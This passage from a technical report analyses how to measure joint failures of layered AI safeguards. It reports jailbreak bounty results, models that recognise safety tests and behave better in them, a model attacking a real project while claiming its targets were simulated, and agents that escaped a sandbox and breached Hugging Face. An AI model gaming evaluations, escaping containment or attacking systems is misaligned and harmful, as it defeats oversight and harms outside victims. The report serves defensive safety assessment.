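Pattern-matching rules cannot be perfect at stopping harm, as the rule layer's misses on cloud systems showed, although their code is simple and may match every listed pattern correctly. Classifiers also have known misses. So q is 1 for either of them, and the bound is no better than A's own miss rate. They may still catch a great deal, but the developer has to show this by measuring joint failures.

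A permission check can depend on what an action does rather than how the agent describes it. If the agent's account has no right to delete production data, the database blocks the deletion even when the agent runs a destructive script under a harmless name. Such a check would also remove one of the common causes in the running example.

Isolation can be just as direct, since an agent with no network connection cannot upload an access token. But many closed environments share the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which has tens of millions of lines of code. If 100,000 lines were too many to support a claim of perfection at Sizewell B, it is hard to see how an assessor could put q at 1% for this kind of isolation.

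Formally verified gates for language-model agents already exist. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two. VeriGuard formally verifies a policy in advance and monitors the agent while it runs, and has reduced the success rate of attacks to nearly zero. Agent-C uses a logic solver to enforce rules about the order of actions, with perfect compliance in tests on retail and airline tasks. These results are promising, but a perfect test score is not evidence that a gate is free of faults, and a proof covers only the rules that somebody wrote down.

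Each of these layers can also serve as B only for the harms it controls. A network block doesn't stop the agent from deleting files inside its own environment, and a permission check doesn't stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon. For other harms, the developer must still measure fallible layers.

A would have to improve as well. Pairing Anthropic's classifier, which has an 11% miss rate, with a gate that had a 1% chance of being imperfect would give a bound of about 1 in 900. To reach 1 in a million with that classifier, the gate's chance of being imperfect, q, would have to be about 9 in a million, far smaller than any value Littlewood and Rushby consider credible.

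### A correct gate with the wrong specification

A gate can do exactly what its specification requires and still allow harm. Suppose a verified permission check forbids deletions from any database labelled "production". If a configuration file mislabels the production database as a test database, the check follows its specification and allows the agent to delete data from it.

Littlewood and Rushby describe a similar failure on an Airbus A340 in 2005. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between tanks, and the aircraft used whichever computer seemed healthier. A fault in that computer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning system suppressed that device's low-fuel alarm unless both computers had failed. Two engines stopped although other tanks held plenty of fuel, and the crew made an emergency landing in Amsterdam.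 The requirements for judging whether a computer was healthy were wrong, and this affected both the fuel control and the warning.

Wrong specifications can also make a gate intervene when it should not. In 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and was actually rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. An AI gate could do similar damage by blocking a command that would have stopped a runaway process.

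An incomplete specification brings back the dependence that the bound was meant to avoid. Suppose 1 harmful demand in 1,000 falls outside B's specification. If A misses those demands at its usual rate of 1 in 1,000, they add 1 joint failure per million harmful demands. But they may be exactly the demands that A misses, and then B would add no protection. The assessor's 1% therefore has to include the chance that the specification is incomplete, which a proof about the code does not reduce.

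Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors check properties taken directly from the safety case. On the A340, such a monitor would have checked how fuel was distributed among the tanks and could have raised an alarm much earlier. For an agent, the monitor would define protected data by its contents, not by a label that someone can get wrong. Developers cannot yet reliably automate the work of turning informal policies into rules that a machine can check, which Bensalem and colleagues describe as an open problem. ShieldAgent, one of the systems they cite, extracted rules from policy documents with 90.1% recall, so it missed about one relevant rule in ten.

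### Contracts between layers

Bensalem and colleagues propose dividing the work explicitly among three layers. A user layer checks an agent's plan against the user's intentions and the applicable policies. An operational layer checks that the system is certified for the current conditions. A functional layer monitors the action as it happens. In their example, a care robot visits residents' rooms. The user layer checks that the robot has permission to enter, the operational layer checks that no medical procedure is under way, and the functional layer checks that the robot does not collide with anyone.

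Each layer has a probabilistic contract, which states what the layer will guarantee, and with what probability, if certain assumptions hold. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, then however the failures are related,

P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

If each of the three guarantees holds 99.9% of the time, the system is safe at least 99.7% of the time. The failure rates add instead of multiplying because each layer handles a different danger, so all three guarantees must hold. The developer can get an exact figure by multiplying p_U, the probability that the user guarantee holds, by the probability that the operational guarantee holds given that the user guarantee does, and then by the probability that the functional guarantee holds given that both others do. Bensalem and colleagues give only illustrative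 values for these probabilities, which are difficult to estimate because each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it.

They also note that if several layers use the same language model, an adversarial prompt or an unfamiliar situation could make all of those layers fail at once. In their design, shared failures make the bound too pessimistic. If the three layers always failed together, the system would be safe 99.9% of the time, not 99.7%. In a stack where any one layer can stop the harm, shared failures make a figure based on independence too optimistic.

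Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the functional layer on a model of the robot's physical movement that shares no parameters with the language model. They also suggest using different language models in different layers, but expect some correlation to remain, partly because every layer works from the same plan.

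## What adversarial testing shows, and what happens when models recognise tests

Layers built on different language models still share some weaknesses, and an attacker can search for them. A joint failure probability is an average over demands from a stated source, which for accidental harm is ordinary use of the system. An attacker picks each demand after seeing what the layers block. This leaves the tester without a fixed distribution to sample from, which undermines the idea of a failure rate.

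Suppose one wording in a million gets a harmful command past both of the agent's gates. If wordings were chosen at random, the gates would fail together once per million demands. But an attacker who finds such a wording will keep using it, so the share of that attacker's demands that end in joint failure rises from zero to nearly 100%. To estimate the overall rate of joint failure, the tester would need to know how many attackers there are, how long each keeps trying and whether they share what they find. Even if that wording is blocked, the attackers then try others.

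### Effort, success and time

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, a developer invites people to try to break the safeguards and often pays those who succeed. The developer can report how many hours the testers spent, what share of them succeeded, how long the first success took, and how many attempts per thousand succeeded.

The share of testers who succeed comes closest to an ordinary probability, because the sample consists of people instead of demands. If 183 people try and all fail, the zero-failure formula puts a 95% upper limit of 1.6% on the share of similar people who would succeed. "Similar" means recruited in the same way and given the same tools, time and rewards, so the limit doesn't apply to a well-funded team working for a year.

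Even if only a small share of attackers succeed, a successful attack is also likely when many people try. If each of 1,000 attackers independently has a 1 in 339 chance of success, there is about a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, and that person can publish the method.

Time to first success measures how much work an attack takes. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, but they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. These times depend on the attacker as well as the safeguards, so they could fall again if attackers get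 better automated tools.

### Anthropic's public exercises

Anthropic has published detailed results for layered safeguards built around constitutional classifiers, which are models trained to block text that breaks written rules about what content is allowed. One classifier screened users' messages to Claude and another screened its answers, so a successful attacker had to get past both classifiers and Claude's own refusal training.

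In the first exercise, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues invited 405 people to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that worked on all ten. Anthropic's summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), lists 183 active participants. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, although Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

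The layers sometimes failed together in that exercise. Testers extracted some harmful information, and each harmful answer that reached them was a joint failure on that question. The exercise showed that no single method worked on all ten questions. This matters because a weapons programme needs help with many steps, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that the joint failure rate per demand is low.

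One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the output classifier had flagged the harmful content, but the surrounding software delivered up to 128 more tokens after the flag, so some of that content still got out. Testing the classifier alone would not have found this fault.

The prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic worked on reducing the refusals, and in February 2025 it invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of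 $55,000.

If the week had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic would have reported no successes. The results of the two exercises are compatible even if we ignore the differences between the systems. At 95% confidence, zero successes in 4,720 hours are consistent with a true rate as high as about one success per 1,600 hours, so one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is not surprising.

Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. The classifiers also stayed the same all week, while in normal service Anthropic could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and then update the safeguards. The grader itself sometimes failed. It refused to mark about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question,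 and a second marking would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions.

### Comparing successive versions

Anthropic later changed the stack. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange" classifier, which evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. To reduce computation, they then had a lightweight classifier screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. In the final version, the lightweight classifier is a probe, a simple classifier that takes the protected model's internal activity as input.

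They compared the versions by counting "high-risk" attacks. An attack was high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The intervals in the last column treat every query as an independent trial.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk attacks found | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 10 to 32 |
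| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 3 to 21 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 to 28 |

The estimated rate fell by almost three-quarters, but the intervals overlap heavily. If the final version were no better than the first, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger, because testers build on their earlier attempts. The versions protected different Claude models, and the rewards and questions also changed. So the results suggest an improvement but don't establish its size.

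The testers spent about 1,736 hours in total on the final version and found one high-risk attack, though the person who found it needed only 30. The total is a better guide to the effort required of an attacker who can't tell in advance which approach will work. The 30 hours may matter more to a defender who faces many attackers at once, because one of them could happen to succeed that quickly.

No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that made the two-stage version answer all the questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. A confidence limit based on the bounty results would therefore not have covered attacks by these experts.

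### Does correlation matter against an attacker?

Some critics of defence in depth for AI make a good case that measuring how often layers fail together is beside the point, because an intelligent adversary can make layers fail together when they normally would not. Suppose two gates each independently miss 1 harmful command in 1,000. An attacker who tries commands at random needs about a million attempts to get past both. An attacker who can tell which gate blocked a command, and can change what one gate reacts to without affecting the other, needs about 1,000 attempts to beat the first gate and another 1,000 to beat the second. In both cases, the gates' failures on ordinary demands have zero correlation.

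Correlation measured on attacks may still help a developer choose layers. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming. Scores from the probe and an external classifier, a separate model that reads the text, were less correlated than scores from two external classifiers. The pair that included the probe also stopped more attacks. But nobody had adapted this fixed set of exchanges to the new combination. An attack on the assembled stack, like the one Alotaibi and Ahmed ran in August 2026, tests the combination more directly.

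Many harms involve no adversary, which is the better reply to the critics. When a coding agent misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong branches, nobody has chosen the command to get past the gates. Such accidents follow an operational profile, so a tester can estimate how often both gates miss them. Much unskilled misuse follows one too. Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned with non-experts, who cannot easily check scientific answers and need reliable help with many steps. A developer can sample the requests of people who simply ask for what they want.

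This reply is limited because an unskilled person can copy a skilled person's jailbreak. If 1 demand in 10,000 comes from someone using a published method that always works, those demands add 100 joint failures per million demands, however rare accidental failures are. The profile can also change overnight when someone posts a new method. A developer can therefore reasonably claim a failure rate for accidents, but should report attacks separately, stating who tried and how much effort the attacks took.

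### Models that suspect a test

Even a test of accidental failures can mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure doesn't show how often the model was sure of this, or how often the suspicion changed its behaviour.

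Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to that question. An investigator used tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the safety results for the effect of awareness.

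Suspicion of being tested also seems to be most common where it most weakens the evidence. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the share rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy. An average over all tests would understate the problem in these scenarios.

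Models from more than one company show this pattern. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Neo Research made the finding, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

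Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable cases from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the evaluation. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose moved the success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved the rate substantially in the other.

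An experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that gave them an incentive to take a forbidden shortcut, then added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a model cheats about a fifth as often when told it is being tested, its results in obvious tests are a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

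### Why more clean tests do not help

Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests, always behaves well in those, and fails at its real rate in the rest. The bound from a clean run is then weaker by a factor of 1/(1 − r), just as it is when a grader overlooks a share r of joint failures. If r were 96%, the bound would be 25 times weaker, and supporting a claim of 1 in a million would take 75 million clean tests instead of 3 million. This calculation may still overstate what the tests show, because it assumes that the unrecognised tests are a fair sample of real demands, when they may be the ones with too little at stake to make the model suspicious. If the model recognises every test that offers a chance of serious harm, 1 − r is zero for those demands, and no number of clean tests can bound the failure rate on them.

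If a model might recognise tests, there is a limit to how confident a Bayesian assessor can become that it is safe, just as there is when the tests might not be independent. Suppose the assessor starts with a 90% chance that the model is safe and a 5% chance that it is safe only when it recognises a test. If the model recognises every test, it will pass them all in both cases, so the assessor's belief that it is safe can never exceed 94.7%.

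Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, warns that test awareness should become harder to detect as models improve, because more capable models are likely to be better at hiding it. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If a transcript never mentions a test, an assessor therefore shouldn't take that as proof that the model didn't suspect one.

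When models recognise tests, some layers of a stack are affected more than others. An agent that behaves well throughout a test never sends a harmful action to the gates, so the test doesn't show whether they would stop one. The tester can get round this by writing harmful actions and passing them straight to the gates, as Yang did. A rule check gives the same verdict on the same text in tests and in use, but a language-model judge could recognise a planted action and examine it more strictly than usual. If the agent and the judge are versions of the same model, both could behave well in tests and worse in use, and the tests would not reveal this common cause of failure.

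When a model suspects it is being tested, clean results lose more of their value as evidence than failures do. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real outside software project during an AISI test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then studied its behaviour in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. That is sensible, because a model that attacks whenever it wrongly believes its victims are simulated is dangerous in real use too.

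### Attempts to measure and close the gap

One approach is to make tests harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that tools in a test need to return realistic responses and data, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company, where the models had chances to sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to take part in some of the work. A model that refuses has no opportunity for sabotage, so those runs provide little evidence of what it would have done if it had accepted. AISI later expanded the tests and applied them to newer models, including Mythos Preview.

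Test scenarios are hard to keep realistic. This year's model may recognise a test that fooled last year's, and a tester who needs millions of varied demands can't build each one by hand. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) also reports that experts disagree about how much staged opportunities for misbehaviour can show.

Another approach is to replay a real incident and change one detail at a time. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes replays of the July incident in a simulated copy of the original test. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree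 about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. The replays can't easily separate the two explanations, because the newer models differ in both training and test recognition.

Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of test behaviour with real use does not require fooling the model, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between them directly. A fair comparison needs real cases that closely resemble the test cases, and these are easier to find for common obstacles than for catastrophic actions. The gap could also differ between these two kinds of case, so a small gap for ordinary warnings would not show that a model behaves consistently when the stakes are high.

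All of these measurements concern behaviour common enough to count in a modest number of runs. Suppose a stack passes 3 million tests without a joint failure, but has 10 joint failures per million demands in real use because the agent and the judge are both more careful in tests. The service with 250,000 demands a day would then average 2.5 joint failures a day. The developer could discover the gap within about a day only if somebody noticed harms that every layer had let through.

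## What records of deployed systems can establish

A claim of 1 joint failure in a million requires 3 million demands, which a service that handles 250,000 a day reaches in 12 days. These demands come from the operational profile, so nobody has to guess how users phrase their requests, and the model is less likely to detect signs of a test. But the developer usually doesn't know the outcome of each demand.

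When a gate blocks an action, the system can log the block, and somebody can check later whether the action was harmful. When both gates let a harmful action through, the system logs it as an ordinary permitted action. Joint failures are therefore the events least likely to be recorded as failures. A log with no known joint failures could come from a perfect stack or from a poor one that nobody complained about.

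Counting blocks does not solve this problem, because the number can fall when the agent attempts fewer harmful actions or when the gates miss more of them. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) object in a similar way to a common statistic about self-driving cars, the number of times a human driver takes over. They think extrapolating its trend is useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims.

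It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a safeguard was right to block an action. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Later sensor data can show whether an allowed manoeuvre was safe, but when the monitor intervenes, analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad also find that logs which don't separate missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively.

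### Estimating what both layers missed

Capture–recapture can estimate how many harmful actions two layers both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Applying it to safeguards requires both layers to assess every action, so the developer must run the judge even on actions the rule check has stopped.

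Let a be the number of harmful actions that only the rule check catches, b the number that only the judge catches, and c the number that both catch. If the layers are independent, the judge does equally well on actions the rule check caught and actions it missed, which gives

number missed by both ≈ ab/c

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions. Each of two safeguard layers catches 900 of them, and they have 860 catches in common, so each layer catches 40 that the other misses. The formula gives an estimate of 40 × 40/860, or about 2 shared misses. The actual number is 60, because the layers together catch only 940 actions.

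The estimate is about 32 times too low because the misses are correlated (φ is 0.56). The developer sees only the 940 actions that at least one layer caught. The judge caught 860 of the 900 actions that the rule check caught, so its miss rate appears to be 4.4% when it is really 10%. A large overlap can mean that both layers catch nearly everything, or that they catch the same easy actions and miss the same hard ones.

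Multiplying ab/c by the odds ratio Yang used to compare misses makes the formula exact. The next table applies different odds ratios to the same log.

| Odds ratio | Harmful actions missed by both layers |
|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 2 |
| 2 (the upper end of the range Yang chose) | 4 |
| 8.5 (a pair of judges in Yang's experiment) | 16 |
| 32 (the true value in this example) | 60 |

Every row fits the log perfectly, so the log can't be used to tell which one is right. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that all such estimates need an untestable assumption about how the unseen cases relate to the seen ones, and that models that fit the data identically can give arbitrarily different totals. They advise against producing any estimate if nobody can justify the assumption.

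Adding a third detector lets the estimate allow for dependence between each pair, but it must then assume something about how all three behave together. If every detector is certain to miss disguised scripts, those scripts never enter the counts, however many detectors there are. Software engineers have had similar problems estimating the number of defects in a document that several people inspect. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the models substantially underestimated the number of defects. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, and propose a correction that draws on experience.

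A developer could make a similar correction by measuring the odds ratio on actions already known to be harmful, but this works only if the real misses resemble those actions. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on the two detectors they used to estimate how much of the web contains AI-generated text. On human-written pages, the detectors' false alarms looked independent, with both flagging 5,278 pages against an expected 5,422. On AI-generated text, their misses had correlations of 0.27 and 0.18 in two test sets. The researchers acknowledge that this makes their estimate of AI-generated text too low.

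They left out a third detector because its errors were strongly correlated with those of one of the other two. Both detectors in this pair came from the same company, which may explain the correlation. On one test set, the third detector missed 36% of the texts that the related one missed, but only 4% of those that the related one caught. These percentages imply an odds ratio of about 13, so the overlap formula would estimate the pair's shared misses at less than a tenth of their true number. False alarms are much easier to collect than misses in a deployed system, but the web study suggests that independent false alarms are poor evidence of independent misses.

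### The record of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have the longest public record of any AI system whose failures can kill people, and crashes are much easier to notice than an AI agent's mistakes. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimated that demonstrating reliability on injuries and deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) starts from the US rate of about one road death per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

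Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

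These results support a strong claim about injuries. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. With three events, the one-sided 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate of such crashes is about 0.029 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate.

The records don't yet support a similar claim about deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. Fatal crashes are a subset of serious ones, so the upper limit for serious crashes, 2.9 per 100 million miles, also applies to them. That limit is nearly three times the national death rate in RAND's calculation, so the published categories can't show that the cars kill fewer people.

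The comparison also covers only surface streets in five metropolitan areas with little or no snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have cited the cars' restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limit on the data. The miles come from many software releases, so the average may not apply to the newest one. Waymo uses a separate safety case, not the crash record, to decide whether a release is safe enough.

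The record of driverless cars has two advantages that records of AI safeguards lack. American rules require operators to report crashes, including minor ones, so the record of outcomes is nearly complete. Miles are also easy to count, whereas a developer who wants to count demands on a safeguard must first recognise which actions were harmful.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents left a closed test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident partly to the models' behaviour and partly to gaps in the safeguards.

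| Layer | What happened |
|---|---|
| The models' own training | Some agents refused to take part, but others continued after noting that the attack was probably unauthorised |
| Closed environment | Agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a shared software service |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | OpenAI did not run it on these tests |
| Classifiers and action review from OpenAI's products | OpenAI did not apply them to these tests |
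| Security alerts and staff | On-call staff let the tests continue after an early alert |

The last row comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which dates the alert to 27 June. Two of the five layers were absent, and an alert worked but did not lead anyone to stop the tests, so the incident was not simply a case of five layers missing the same demand. Multiplying the miss rates of all five would have counted protection that the tests did not have.

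OpenAI later found that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In another retrospective test, the setup and instructions used in ChatGPT made the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Both results suggest the missing layers would have helped. But OpenAI ran these tests knowing what had happened, and an alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

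Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the break-in before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July, after one of its own monitoring tools raised an alert, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. A count of joint failures based on OpenAI's records on 16 July would have missed this one, although in late May an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

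### One known failure and an unknown number of demands

An incident like this proves that the joint failure probability is above zero, but estimating that probability requires the number of demands, n. With one failure in n demands, the one-sided 95% lower limit is about 0.051/n. If the developer is sure that there were no other failures, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 4.74/n.

| Number of demands | Lower limit, per million | Upper limit, per million |
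|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51 | 4,740 |
| 1 million | 0.051 | 4.7 |
| 1 billion | 0.000051 | 0.0047 |

If nobody knows n, the failure is compatible with any row. A critic needs a maximum for n to claim that the rate is at least some value. The developer, to claim that it is at most some value, needs a minimum for n and good reason to think that no other joint failure went unnoticed. If only one in ten joint failures is noticed, one known failure suggests that about ten occurred.

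Choosing a system to study because it failed can also distort the estimate. If 1,000 systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a joint failure this year, the chance that at least one of them fails is 63%. An investigator who studies only a system that failed will greatly overestimate the rate for the rest.

The July incident also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as one failure. The agents left each other messages on an improvised board, so many of them could use what one had discovered. An analyst could count one joint failure or a separate failure for each harmful command, but the commands were far from independent.

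A known failure is more useful for finding causes. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents behind most of the activity had also used unusually large amounts of reasoning. Testers can now include long attempts at apparently impossible tasks among their demands, though nobody knows how often such attempts end in joint failure.

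### Carrying evidence across versions

Developers change their models and safeguards often, and each change starts a new record. If the service with 250,000 demands a day replaces its judge every week, each version handles 1.75 million demands. Even if the developer knew every outcome and none was a joint failure, the 95% upper limit on each version's joint failure rate would be about 1.7 in a million.

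An assessor can use some of the evidence from an old version by arguing that the new version is no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how strongly this argument supports a claim about a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. The claim is that the car fails on at most 1 summer scenario in 1,000. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails on at most 1 scenario in 10,000 in either season, and 90% confident that it does no worse in summer than in winter.

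After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, conservative Bayesian inference gives 84.4% confidence in the claim. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this to about 89.9%. The winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones, and the confidence they add levels off as more accumulate, because no amount of winter driving can remove the doubt about whether summer is worse.

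In this example, the car's software stays the same, and weather and traffic data show adverse scenarios falling from 14% of the total to 9%, which supports the belief that summer is no worse. A developer who replaces a language-model judge has no equally simple reason to think the new one is at least as good. Higher scores on known attacks would help, but the new judge could still miss actions that the old one caught.

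The developer can look for such actions directly by running both versions on the same cases. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) uses this approach for AI systems that analyse studies and change over time. Applied to a stack, its formula becomes

new joint failure rate = old rate + rate of new misses − rate of new catches

The new stack's miss rate can't exceed the old stack's miss rate plus the rate of new misses, which are harmful actions that the old stack would have blocked and the new one allows. This partly avoids the problem of unknown outcomes, because a log of both stacks' verdicts contains every new miss, and people need to grade only the actions that the old stack blocked and the new one allowed.

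Suppose the old stack's joint failure rate is at most 1 in a million, with 95% confidence. If running both versions on 3 million further demands reveals no new misses, the rate of new misses is also at most 1 in a million, with the same confidence. The new stack's rate is then at most 2 in a million, with at least 90% confidence, because the two 5% chances of error add. The comparison still takes 3 million demands, but it needs far less grading than a fresh test.

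The developer doesn't need to compare the old and new stacks if the only change is an added layer that can only block actions, because the new stack will catch every action the old one would have caught. The old limit therefore still holds for the same actions. However, an agent that meets a new refusal may try another route, so even a stricter gate can change which actions the stack has to judge later. Replacing the agent's model changes those actions much more, and comparing the gates on the old agent's actions can't show how they handle the new agent's.

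### Sampled audits and incident reports

Developers can also check for missed demands by having people review a random sample of the requests the stack allowed. If reviewers check 100,000 allowed requests and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that harm gets through on at most 3 in 100,000. But if only 1 request in 10,000 is a demand, the stack could still be missing up to 30% of demands. To show with the same confidence that the safeguards fail together on at most 1 demand in a million, reviewers would have to check about 30 billion requests and find no harm.

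Reviewers will find more failures if they concentrate on requests that another detector rates as suspicious. They still need to check a random sample of the rest, because that detector may also miss a harmful action that every layer missed. If they check 100,000 unsuspicious requests and find no harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm in that group is still 3 in 100,000.

Developers who keep their records can check them again when better detectors become available. After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed stored transcripts and found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during an earlier training run. A later detector can reveal a joint failure that went unnoticed at the time, provided it doesn't share the weaknesses of the safeguards that missed it.

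Human reviewers miss things too. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) compares ways of estimating a defect rate when inspectors are fallible. Capture–recapture requires separate counts of the defects each inspector found alone and those both found. A developer can get these counts by having two people review the same requests, but the estimate will again be too low if both tend to overlook the same kinds of harm.

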